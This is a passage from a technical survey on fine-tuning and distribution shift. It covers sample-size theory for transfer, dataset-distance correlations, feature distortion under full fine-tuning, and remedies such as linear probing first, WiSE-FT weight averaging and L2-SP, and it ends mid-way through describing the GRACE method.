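Small shifts in many features add up. A shift of 0.1 in one feature reduces the effective sample size by 1%, but the same shift in each of 512 independent features leaves only 0.6% of it. These figures don't include error in estimating the importance weights.

Fine-tuning doesn't need importance weights because it trains on target examples directly. Those examples must be labelled, so it matters how many of them a given amount of source data can replace.

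### How much source data replaces target data

Wu and colleagues relate source-target shift to target error for linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The true weights are the same in both domains but the input covariances differ, so the shift is strictly covariate. The algorithm makes one pass through M source examples and then one through N target examples, adjusting the weights by a small step after each example and shrinking the steps over time. Wu and colleagues measure the excess error, which is the squared error on target data beyond what the true weights would produce.

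Their result depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. A direction is a combination of features, such as overall brightness. If the source inputs hardly vary in brightness, we can learn little from them about how brightness affects the label, even if there are many of them. This is harmful if the target inputs vary a lot in brightness, but not if they hardly vary either.

Suppose the two covariance matrices have the same directions and differ only in the variance along each. Let r be the largest ratio of target variance to source variance among the directions that N target examples could usefully learn. Pre-training on source data alone then matches training on N target examples, up to a constant factor, if

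M / log M ≥ (N / log N)² · 4r / (αD).

Here D is roughly the number of directions that can be learned from N target examples, and α describes the tails of the inputs (3 for normally distributed inputs). When r is moderate and the noise is not too small relative to the signal, on the order of N² source examples are enough. For 1,000 target examples, that is about a million source examples, though N² gives only the rate of growth and constants could change the actual number. Fewer source examples may also be enough.

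Fine-tuning relaxes the condition on r. The source data no longer have to cover the directions in which target inputs vary most, because a few target examples are enough to learn those. The source data still have to cover the middle range of directions, which matter for the label but in which target inputs vary too little for a few examples to be enough.

Wu and colleagues construct a case in which pre-training followed by fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than either alone. Only two directions affect the label. The first has variance 1 in the target data but only ε² in the source data, where ε is small. The second has variance 1 in the source data and √ε in the target data, where it is one of about 2/√ε directions with that variance. To bring the excess error below ε, training on target data alone takes at least on the order of ε^(−1.5) examples, because the learner must sort through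 all the directions with variance √ε. Pre-training alone takes at least on the order of ε^(−2), because the source data barely vary in the first direction. Using both takes about ε^(−1) log(1/ε) source examples and ε^(−1) log²(1/ε) target examples. Pre-training learns the second direction, and fine-tuning with small steps learns the first without adding much noise to the rest.

The combined method needs examples at a rate that grows more slowly as the error ε shrinks, so its advantage may appear only at very low errors. If every unstated constant were 1, then at ε = 0.01 it would need about 2,600 examples, compared with 1,000 for target data alone and 10,000 for source data alone. At ε = 10⁻⁶ it would need about 205 million, compared with a billion for target data alone and a trillion for source data alone. Most of the combined method's examples are target examples, so "a little fine-tuning"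 is little only compared with training on target data alone.

Wu and colleagues show the effect at ordinary sample sizes in simulations with 200 input features. They used the same set of source variances each time but reversed the order of the k largest, so that the direction with the most target variance had the least source variance of the k.

- With k = 5, pre-training alone matched training on target data.
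- With k = 10, pre-training alone was clearly worse, but a small amount of fine-tuning after 5,000 source examples closed the gap.
- With k = 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training from scratch.

The largest ratio of target to source variance in this design is k², so it rises from 25 to 400. The Fréchet distance between the inputs, assuming zero means, rises only from about 1.2 to 1.7. A distance can therefore understate a change that makes pre-training almost useless, because it gives no extra weight to directions in which the source barely varies. The true weights also changed with k, so the three problems differ in more than their inputs, but comparing methods within each problem is still fair.

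### Directions that the target examples do not cover

Wu and colleagues assume that the source and target share one true rule, which pre-training learns imperfectly. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) instead assume that pre-training learns the source rule θ_S perfectly, but that the target rule θ_T is different. Fine-tuning continues until the network fits all n target examples exactly. There are fewer examples than features, so many rules fit, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point.

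The fine-tuned weights then agree with θ_T in every direction that the target examples span and keep their values from θ_S in all the others. The expected squared error is

‖ Σ^½ P (θ_T − θ_S) ‖²,

where Σ is the covariance of the target inputs and P keeps only the directions that the examples do not span. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, the source weights are (1, 1) and the target weights are (3, 2). One target example with features (1, 0) moves the weights to (3, 1). The first weight is now right and the second is off by 1, so the squared error equals the variance of the second feature. If that variance is 0.01, the error hardly matters. If it is 4, it matters a good deal.

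This is concept shift. Under strict covariate shift, the two rules are the same, and the formula gives zero error for any input distribution because it assumes perfect pre-training. With a finite amount of noisy source data, the covariance of the source inputs also matters, as it does in the work of Wu and colleagues.

The number of target examples, n, determines which differences between the source and target rules matter most. In the upper bound that Shachaf and colleagues derive, the contribution from directions with high target variance falls as n^(−1.5), and that from low-variance directions falls as n^(−0.5). They tested this with 1,000 features, 50 with variance 1.5 and the rest with variance 0.3. One pair of rules differed only in the high-variance directions and another only in the low-variance ones, by the same total amount. With very few examples, the low-variance pair had the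 lower error. With more examples the order reversed, and the high-variance pair's error dropped to zero well before n reached 1,000. A single measure of the distance between the rules therefore could not rank the two pairs correctly at both sample sizes.

Shachaf and colleagues also compared their bound with real errors on MNIST. A network learned to distinguish one pair of digits, such as 2 and 3, and was then fine-tuned on another pair, such as 5 and 6. Both the inputs and the meaning of the labels change, so this is not covariate shift. Over 20 task pairs with 15 target examples, the bound accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68% for the plain distance between the two rules. With 30 examples, the figures were 69% and 62%. Computing the bound requires θ_T, which the learner is trying to find, so the bound is more useful for explaining results than for predicting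 them.

Error on the target data also depends on the network's architecture. A deep linear network multiplies several matrices together, so it can represent only the same functions as a single layer, but gradient descent trains it differently. If the target rule is a positive multiple of the source rule, even one a hundred times larger, an infinitely deep linear network that started from suitably balanced weights reaches zero error after a single target example, while a one-layer network generally does not.

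### How long the starting point matters

With enough target data, a network trained from scratch can catch up with a fine-tuned one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*, offer an explanation. They let Δ be an upper limit on the difference between the gradients of the source loss and the target loss at any setting of the weights. Using M_S unchanged gives an excess error of order Δ² at most. After fine-tuning on n target examples, the bound is of order

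log(nΔ²) / n.

The gap between the domains appears only inside a logarithm in the bound for the fine-tuned network. With n = 1,000, raising Δ² from 1 to 100 multiplies this bound by only 1.7, while the bound for the unchanged network grows by a factor of 100. Doubling n to 2,000 nearly halves the bound for the fine-tuned network.

This evidence is limited because the actual error could depend strongly on Δ even if its upper bound depends on it only weakly. The analysis also assumes that source data are plentiful and that both tasks use the same weights. And Δ compares losses, which depend on the labels as well as the inputs, so it does not measure covariate shift.

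Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that source data similar to the target data remain useful during fine-tuning. The researchers grouped the ImageNet images by class, or by cluster if pre-training had used no labels, and used a form of optimal transport to find the groups most similar to the target classes. They then trained on those images and the target images together. On eight image datasets, this improved on ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 2.93% when the pre-trained network was self-supervised. Because the method also adds training data, the gain cannot all be attributed to similarity.

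Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Transfer Learning*, write the target label as a weighted sum of features learned from source data, plus a function Q of the inputs that covers what those features miss, plus noise. In "complete transfer", Q is zero, and the learner only has to find the weights. In "partial transfer", Q depends on a small number d* of combinations of the inputs. In "no transfer", the source features contribute nothing, and the learner must find a function of all d inputs.

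Apart from a term that depends on the amount of source data, the error bounds for complete, partial and no transfer shrink at very different rates as the number m of target examples grows. The rate is m^(−1/2) for complete transfer and m^(−β/(2(d*+1+2β))) for partial transfer, where β describes how smooth the functions are. For no transfer, d* is replaced by d, the number of input variables. With β = 1, halving this part of the bound takes 4 times as many target examples under complete transfer, about 1,000 times as many under partial transfer with d* = 2, and 67 million times as many under no transfer with only 10 input variables. These are worst-case rates, and real functions are usually easier to learn. The cases differ in how much of the target rule the source features leave out, which the distance between the source and target inputs does not show.

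### Correlations between distance and transfer

Experiments can test whether dataset distances track the results of fine-tuning in spite of these complications. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi compared the OTDD, their distance between labelled datasets, with transferability, which they describe as the relative decrease in error due to pre-training:

100 × (error without transfer − error with transfer) / error without transfer.

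A drop in error from 10% to 8% gives a transferability of 20, and so does a drop from 1% to 0.8%. The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction, so a decrease in error comes out negative.

Their first experiment used five datasets of small images: two of digits (MNIST and USPS) and one each of handwritten letters, Japanese characters and clothing. For each pair, they trained a small network on one dataset, froze its two convolutional layers, and retrained the three layers above them on the other, using ten random seeds. The distance between datasets correlated strongly and significantly with transferability. The handwritten letters were the closest dataset to MNIST and also the best source for it.

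Only the pairs of MNIST and USPS come close to covariate shift, since both datasets have the labels 0 to 9. In the other pairs the classes change too, so the correlation cannot show that the distance between inputs alone is related to the errors.

The second experiment is more informative about inputs because it held the target fixed. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi cropped or rotated the MNIST digits, trained on each version, and fine-tuned on USPS. Cropping brought the digits closer to USPS and improved transfer, while most rotations moved them further away and worsened it. This is close to strict covariate shift for crops and small rotations, but not for a 180-degree rotation, which turns a 6 into a 9 without changing its label. They found a similar relation when they varied the colours and brightness of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and fine-tuned on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. The source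 and target labels differ in that experiment, but every version of the source has the same labels, so only the images vary between comparisons. They discarded pairs whose accuracy varied too much between runs, which may have made the relation look more consistent.

For text, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on all of one dataset, then on 100 examples per class from another. The seven datasets included news, encyclopaedia entries and product reviews. The source is the first fine-tuning dataset, not BERT's original training text. Distance again correlated with transferability, but the extra stage often made the results much worse than fine-tuning BERT directly. Even the best of several sources may therefore be worse than none, and ranking them by distance does not show when this happens. The shift is not covariate, since most pairs of datasets have different classes. The Amazon and Yelp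 reviews each appear as two datasets, one with five ratings and one with two, so the labels can differ even when the kind of text is the same.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated much of this with their faster, sliced version of the distance. They measured the performance gap, which is the accuracy from fine-tuning on the full target dataset minus the accuracy of the adapted network. This gap should correlate positively with distance.

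| Experiment | Sliced OTDD | Other distances |
|---|---|---|
| Small images, performance gap | Rank correlation 0.40 | OTDD with normal approximation 0.40; two others 0.37 and 0.16 |
| Text datasets, performance gap | Linear correlation 0.48 | Exact OTDD 0.48 |
| Altered Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10, accuracy | Rank correlation −0.74 | Exact OTDD −0.70 |

The correlation is strongest in the experiment with a fixed target and a fixed set of source labels. Differences between targets may weaken the correlation in the other two, but three experiments are too few to establish this. Nguyen and colleagues also split Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes each, trained a network on one task, and retrained only its last layer on another. They report a strong correlation between distance and the gain in accuracy. All ten tasks use photographs from the same collection, so they differ mainly in their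 classes.

### Changing the shapes and then the physics

A study of airflow separates the two kinds of shift more cleanly. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a neural surrogate, a network that predicts the solution of a physical equation in place of a slow numerical solver. They pre-trained it on 254,909 simulated flows around one family of airfoils (wing cross-sections), then fine-tuned it on a second family with different shapes.

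The target data came in two versions. In one, the solver used the same turbulence model as for the source data, so the same shape at the same speed and angle would have the same flow. This is covariate shift, apart from a slightly finer grid. In the other, the solver also modelled the transition from smooth to turbulent flow near the surface, so the flow can differ for the same shape, speed and angle, and p(y|x) changes as well. The ranges of speed, angle and Reynolds number were identical throughout.

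Before any adaptation, the network's average error in the lift coefficient was 0.027 on new airfoils from the source family and 0.495 on a second family, which differed only by covariate shift because the physics was the same. Predicting zero lift every time would have been almost as accurate on the second family. Fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations reduced the error on that family to 0.038, while a network trained from scratch on the same simulations reached 0.053.

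Errors before fine-tuning were a poor predictor of errors after it. The unadapted network had a lower error on the target with changed physics (0.330) than on the target with the same physics, but only because the lift values in the changed-physics dataset were smaller. After fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations, its error with the changed physics was 0.046, higher than with the same physics. Even a tight bound on the error of M_S would therefore have ranked the two targets in the wrong order for error after fine-tuning.

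Pochinapeddi and colleagues express the value of pre-training as a ratio. If a network trained from scratch needs 3,250 target examples to match one fine-tuned on 1,000, the gain is 3.25.

| Target examples for fine-tuning | Gain, same physics | Gain, changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 1.70 |

With 1,000 examples, pre-training helped more when only the shapes changed. With 5,000, it helped more when the physics changed too, probably because the network trained from scratch caught up sooner on the easier target. With all the target data (about 35,000 simulations), the error of the network trained from scratch was within 0.0004 of the fine-tuned network's when the physics stayed the same and within 0.0013 when it changed. Error remained higher on the target with changed physics, even when pre-training helped more there.

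The choice of target examples also mattered. When the source and target had the same physics, spreading 1,000 simulations over many airfoils, instead of simulating fewer airfoils under more conditions, raised the gain from 3.3 to 4.0. When the physics differed, the gain went from 2.6 to 2.7, which is within the variation between samples. The source data already covered the range of speeds and angles, so the target data could concentrate on new shapes, but no choice of shapes could make up for the physics missing from the source data.

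Most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the pre-trained features. Pochinapeddi and colleagues froze the pre-trained weights and trained small additional layers beside them, which recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch. The same layers beside a frozen random network did far worse than training from scratch. Retraining only the output layer and the normalisation settings was no better than training from scratch, so the shift involved more than a rescaling of the output.

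The estimated gap between the two gains at 1,000 examples is 0.68, but it is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.25 for a new replication. When other curves were fitted between the measured sample sizes, the gain with the same physics ranged from 2.81 to 4.83, though it remained the larger of the two. The study used one architecture, one pre-trained network and three samples of target data, so the reversal needs replication elsewhere.

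### From correlation to prediction

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi calculated the correlation between the OTDD and transferability over the dataset pairs they tested. They call the OTDD "highly predictive" of transferability, but a prediction would require fitting the relation on some datasets and then forecasting the result for a new one.

The correlations are uncertain because they come from only five datasets, which yield 20 ordered pairs of source and target. If 20 independent pairs had a correlation of 0.40, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs are not independent. Each dataset appears in eight of the 20, so one unusual dataset, such as the clothing images, can influence the whole result. Resampling entire datasets instead of pairs would give an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

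Even a well-established correlation may have only modest practical use. If distance and performance follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.40, ranking two randomly chosen source-target pairs by distance predicts which has better performance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation with an absolute value of 0.74 raises this to about 77%.

When targets differ in difficulty, which one benefits more from pre-training can depend on how the benefit is measured. Suppose pre-training reduces the error on an easy target from 1% to 0.5% and on a hard one from 40% to 30%. The easy target has the larger relative reduction in error (50% against 25%), but the hard one has the larger gain in accuracy (10 percentage points against 0.5). A source-target distance could therefore correlate well with one measure and badly with the other.

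Pooling the targets can even reverse the relation. Suppose two sources lie at distances 1 and 2 from an easy target and leave performance gaps of 2 points and 1 point. Two others lie at distances 5 and 6 from a hard target and leave gaps of 12 and 11 points. The correlation over all four pairs is 0.94, yet for each target the more distant source leaves the smaller gap. The shelter is choosing a source for one target, so it needs the correlation among sources for that target. The experiments with altered source images come closest to measuring this, but they compare versions of one source dataset rather than different datasets.

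Finally, a correlation measured with one amount of target data may not hold with another. The text experiments used 100 examples per class, and the ranking could differ at 10,000. Shachaf and colleagues found such a reversal in linear regression, and Pochinapeddi and colleagues found one in airflow. A single distance between two datasets can't explain these reversals. A pilot study can mislead in the same way. An engineer who tested both airfoil projects with 1,000 simulations would conclude that pre-training helps more on the one with unchanged physics, but that conclusion would be wrong if the plan was to collect 5,000 simulations for each.

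## How fine-tuning changes a network's behaviour on inputs unlike the target data

A network with a low error on kennel photographs may still have a high error on the infrared images or sunny snapshots that the shelter may receive later. Full fine-tuning can even do worse on such inputs than a linear probe on the same pre-trained features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attribute this to feature distortion. While the network learns a new last layer, its lower layers also change, but only along directions present in the target data. The features of other inputs change less, so the new last layer fits them poorly.

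### A network with three weights

A simple example is a network that computes v(b1·x1 + b2·x2), where the sum in brackets is its only feature and v is its last layer. The correct output is x1 + x2 for every input. Pre-training has found the ideal feature, b = (1, 1), but the new last layer starts at v = 0. x2 is 0 in all the target data. In the shelter example, x2 might be the strength of the sunlight, which is absent from every kennel photograph.

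Linear probing freezes b and learns v = 1. The network is then right everywhere, including on inputs with sunlight.

Full fine-tuning also changes b. With very small steps (gradient flow), the weights move as follows, where c is a positive constant:

dv/dt = c(1 − v·b1)·b1, db1/dt = c(1 − v·b1)·v, db2/dt = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b1 gives the same right-hand side, so v² − b1² stays at its initial value of −1. Training stops when v·b1 = 1, and the only positive weights that meet both conditions are b1 = 1.272 and v = 0.786. The network fits the target data perfectly, but it outputs 0.786 for the input (0, 1), where the correct output is 1. If b2 had also grown to 1.272, the feature would only have changed scale and the output would still be correct.

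Stopping early doesn't help, because the answer for (0, 1) is v, which climbs from 0 to 0.786 and is closest to 1 at the end of training. But the starting value of v matters a good deal. Training ends with an answer of 0.954 when v starts at 0.9, and 1.817 when it starts at 2.

The advantage of linear probing depends on good pre-trained features. If pre-training had left b = (0.5, 1), a linear probe would need v = 2 to fit the target data and would output 2 for (0, 1). Full fine-tuning from v = 0 would give 0.94 for the same input.

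The direction of the shift also matters more than its size. The input (10, 0) is much further from typical target data than (0, 1), yet the fine-tuned network gives the correct output for (10, 0).

### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues prove a general result for networks of the form f(x) = vᵀBx, in which the matrix B turns d input variables into k features. They make these assumptions:

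- The true rule has the same form, with weights B\* and v\*, for target and shifted inputs alike. The shift is therefore strictly covariate.
- The pre-trained features are good: B lies within a small distance ε of B\*, apart from a possible rotation.
- The shift is large, in the sense that shifted inputs vary in every direction while the target examples leave more than k directions uncovered.
- The last layer starts at zero or at random values.

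Then, at every moment of full fine-tuning, the root-mean-square error on the shifted inputs is at least

√σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here σ is the smallest mean square of the shifted inputs in any direction, and w\* is the true rule written as weights on the inputs. The angle θ is the largest between the pre-trained features and the uncovered directions, and the bound requires cos θ > 0. The quantity φ measures how far the last layer starts from the right one, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

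If the features are perfect, ε is 0 and full fine-tuning always has some error on shifted inputs, while linear probing has none. If the features are poor, the expression can fall below zero, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also show that with imperfect features, full fine-tuning has the lower error on the target data, because it can improve the features, while linear probing leaves them unchanged. The better method therefore depends on which inputs the network will receive.

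### Ten shifts in real images

Kumar and colleagues then tested deep networks, to which the proof does not apply. They fine-tuned on six image datasets and measured accuracy on ten shifted datasets with the same classes. They used the shifted images only for testing, and chose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on held-out target images. The table gives percentage accuracy on six of the ten shifts; the other four come from ImageNet.

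| Target data | Shifted data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 | Other members of the same 30 categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | Other kinds of the same 17 animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
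| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average over all ten shifts | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On the target data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, linear probing 82.9%, and probing followed by fine-tuning 85.7%. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original datasets closely, so their inputs should contain hardly any new directions.

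The quality of the pre-trained features affected the results as the theory predicts. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pre-trained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted images and linear probing 66%. Early stopping did not generally remove full fine-tuning's disadvantage. Even when they used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

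The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of target images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The target features moved further, as predicted, but only slightly. In the linear theory, features along directions the target data does not cover do not move at all. On the satellite images, the shifted features moved further than the target ones. A deep network uses the same weights for all its inputs, which may be why training on some images moves the features of others so much.

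### Probing first, then fine-tuning

If learning the last layer and the features together causes the problem, one remedy is to learn the last layer first. Kumar and colleagues train a linear probe on the frozen features, then fine-tune the whole network starting from that probe. In the three-weight example, the probe reaches v = 1, which already gives zero target error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Their proof that the method avoids distortion covers only cases like this one, where the features are perfect.

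The method improved on full fine-tuning by about 1 point on target data and 10 points on shifted data. On Living-17, it moved the features of target images by 0.0011, about a seventeenth as far as full fine-tuning did. Without DomainNet, the average gain on shifted data falls to about 8 points. Four of the other nine shifts share ImageNet as their target data, so the ten results are not independent.

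Two other remedies act on the same mechanism. One is to make the last layer learn faster than the rest. In the three-weight example, making it learn ten times faster gives a final v of 0.957 instead of 0.786. The other, L2-SP, adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values. If the penalty applies only to b, the example network ends at b1 = 1 and v = 1, which is correct for every input. On Living-17, both methods closed part of the gap.

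| Method on Living-17 | Target accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| L2-SP on the feature weights | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Last layer learns ten times faster | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 97.8 | 82.6 |

The ranking can change when the target task needs a feature that pre-training did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network of ReLU units, each outputting a weighted sum of the inputs or zero, whichever is larger. The true rule is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pre-training has learned m of them, and fine-tuning must learn the last.

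A linear probe cannot represent the missing unit, so it compensates by giving the known units the wrong output weights. Full fine-tuning then has to correct these weights and distorts the known units in the process. Probing first therefore only delays the distortion. In a simulation with 20 known units, 500 input variables and 4,000 target examples, probing first did well in the early passes through the data but then got worse, and its final distortion was about as large as that of full fine-tuning alone.

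Training the last layer much faster and applying L2-SP to the hidden weights both kept the distortion low and gave the best test results, though they needed more passes. Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the last layer trains infinitely faster, the number of target examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, however many units pre-training has supplied. Learning all the units from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. The proof assumes that the true units point in perpendicular directions and that d is at least of order m².

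These results need not contradict those on Living-17. Kumar and colleagues tried training the last layer only ten times faster than the other layers, stopped training when target validation accuracy was best, and may have started from features that already included most of what the task needed. Boursier and Flammarion measure damage to the pre-trained features directly, but they do not measure errors under covariate shift, because they draw their test inputs from the same distribution as their fine-tuning inputs.

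### Averaging the two networks' weights

Another remedy leaves fine-tuning alone and partly undoes it afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call it WiSE-FT. One fine-tunes M_S in the usual way to get M_T, and then averages each weight of the two networks:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_S + α·θ_T.

The result is M_S at α = 0 and M_T at α = 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing else is known. The average is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running M_T.

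The method needs an M_S that can already do the task. Wortsman and colleagues mainly used CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web. To classify images without further training, CLIP encodes a caption such as "a photo of a puppy" for each class and uses the encodings as its last layer. A network whose last layer is new and untrained has no comparable last-layer weights to include in the average.

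Suppose the three-weight network has imperfect features, b = (0.5, 1), but a working last layer, v = 1. Before fine-tuning, it outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), where the correct output is 1, and correctly outputs 1 for (0, 1). Full fine-tuning corrects the first output but raises the second to 1.20. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives outputs of 0.73 and 1.10, which removes half of the error added to the second output but also loses about half of the improvement in the first.

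Classifiers can achieve a better trade-off, because a prediction stays right as long as the correct class keeps the highest logit. With CLIP, weight averaging raised accuracy on five shifts from ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points. On six further shifts, averaging with α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned network and lowered accuracy on the target data by at most 0.3 points.

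Averaging the weights of two deep networks often produces a network no better than one with random weights. M_S and M_T are an exception because M_T started from M_S, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact shape of the error along that line as an open problem.

Their results also show a loss that feature distortion cannot explain. Training only CLIP's last layer on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered average accuracy on the five shifts from 73.3% to 71.8%. The features were frozen, so the loss must come from the last layer, which had become specialised to the target data. Linear probing may preserve more accuracy on shifted inputs than full fine-tuning, but less than leaving M_S unchanged.

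Later results suggest that averaging helps most when M_S already performs well on the shifted inputs. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on one collection of bird images scored 71.6% on a held-out collection. Averaging with α = 0.5 raised this to 82.3% and raised target accuracy from 91.1% to 91.5%.

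But *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that the same α helped on DomainNet, where CLIP is strong, but not on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs on which CLIP does poorly without fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.2 points on iWildCam, so the dataset alone does not determine whether there is a gain.

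*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a speech recognition model fine-tuned for a language with little training data. On the main held-out recordings, the word error rate was lowest for the purely fine-tuned model and rose steadily as the weights moved back towards those of the original model, M_S. Moving back towards M_S recovers little if M_S is weak on both the target data and the deployment data.

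### Penalties for leaving the pre-trained network

Instead of moving back after training, one can limit how far M_T moves in the first place. L2-SP does so with weights, and *RoFt-Mol* (2025) shows how it relates to averaging. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, L2-SP also ends between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned weights, but with a separate coefficient for each direction:

share of the move that remains = λ / (λ + δ).

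Here λ is the curvature of the target loss in that direction, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum, and δ is the strength of the penalty. With δ = 1, the penalty leaves 90% of the move in a direction with curvature 9, but only 9% in a direction with curvature 0.1. Weights that matter little for the target data therefore stay near their pre-trained values, whereas WiSE-FT applies the same α to every weight.

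A penalty during training can also remove the need to search for α. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a video-search model trained with an extra loss to preserve its general ability reached, in one run, the same point as averaging a model trained without that loss. But more elaborate constraints do not always gain much over averaging. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compares WiSE-FT with methods that restrict a language model's weight updates. At equal forgetting, most of the restricted models learned more than WiSE-FT by less than 0.01 nats, and with three runs of each, the differences could easily be chance.

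It is less clear what a penalty should preserve. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares several options on three versions of CLIP. Two of these, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The third, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network. Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet, the target data, followed by average accuracy on shifted data.

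| Method | What it preserves | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_S unchanged | Everything | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing explicitly | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| L2-SP | Weights | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| LDIFS | Features | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| CAR-FT | Scores for an image's context | 77.6 / 48.3 | 82.7 / 59.3 | 76.6 / 43.4 |
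| Function-space method | Outputs on altered images | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

Preserving weights did well on shifted data with ViT-B/16 but greatly lowered target accuracy, and it left ViT-B/32 below its pre-trained level on shifted data. Preserving features brought both transformers back to their pre-trained level, but with ResNet-50 it did barely better than full fine-tuning. None of the existing methods that Yuan and colleagues tested kept ResNet-50's original 43.6% on shifted data. A method that works on one architecture therefore needs to be tested again on another.

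One possible reason is that a network's behaviour can change while its features keep their arrangement. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments that rotate a network's internal activations, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The later layers can still respond differently because they also depend on the orientation of the activations.

Yuan and colleagues instead penalise changes in the function that the network computes. Their procedure has three parts:

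1. Make an altered copy x̃ of each target image x with random changes such as shifts in colour or rotation.
2. Penalise the squared difference between the outputs of M_T and M_S on x̃.
3. Penalise the KL divergence between M_T's own predictions on x and on x̃, so that the alteration does not change its answer.

The full loss is the usual classification loss plus λ₁ times the penalty in step 2 and λ₂ times the penalty in step 3. The altered images stand in for the shifted inputs the shelter does not yet have. In the three-weight example, a penalty on the output for (0, 1) would be ideal, because M_T could satisfy it and still learn the right answer for (1, 0).

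However, random alterations may not produce such an input. Rotating or recolouring a flash photograph cannot turn it into a real infrared image. An altered kennel photograph also still resembles the target data in most ways, so the penalty can make M_T keep mistakes from M_S that fine-tuning should correct.

Both penalties contributed to the results. With ViT-B/32, the consistency penalty in step 3 alone raised shifted accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, still below the pre-trained level. The penalty in step 2 alone recovered that level, and the two together reached 52.2%. The table does not establish that the use of function space was decisive, because the rival penalties compare M_S and M_T on unaltered target images. A fairer test would combine the rival penalties with the altered images and the consistency penalty.

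Keeping the fine-tuned network near M_S can help even where M_S performs badly. On iWildCam photographs from new camera locations, CLIP's ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 15.2% without fine-tuning, 64.1% after full fine-tuning, 68.0% with L2-SP and 78.3% with the function-space method. CLIP's features may be useful for these animals even though its caption-based last layer is not. With ResNet-50, the function-space method was only 0.1 points more accurate than the next-best method.

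### Controlling curvature

Curvature can also be a target of fine-tuning in its own right. In a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and in a flat one they do not. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, combine a search for flat minima with a penalty on changes in the features. Their method, GRACE, freezes the pre-trained weights and trains LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices that it adds to them. Each training step then goes roughly as follows:

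1. Compute the features and classification loss for ordinary target images.
2. Make adversarial copies of the images, with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors.
3. Find small changes to the weights that raise the loss, allowing more complex changes in layers with higher curvature.
4. Compare three feature vectors for each image: those of the original, of the adversarial copy, and of the original under the changed weights.
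5. Update the adapters to lower the loss even under these changes, while keeping the three vectors close together.

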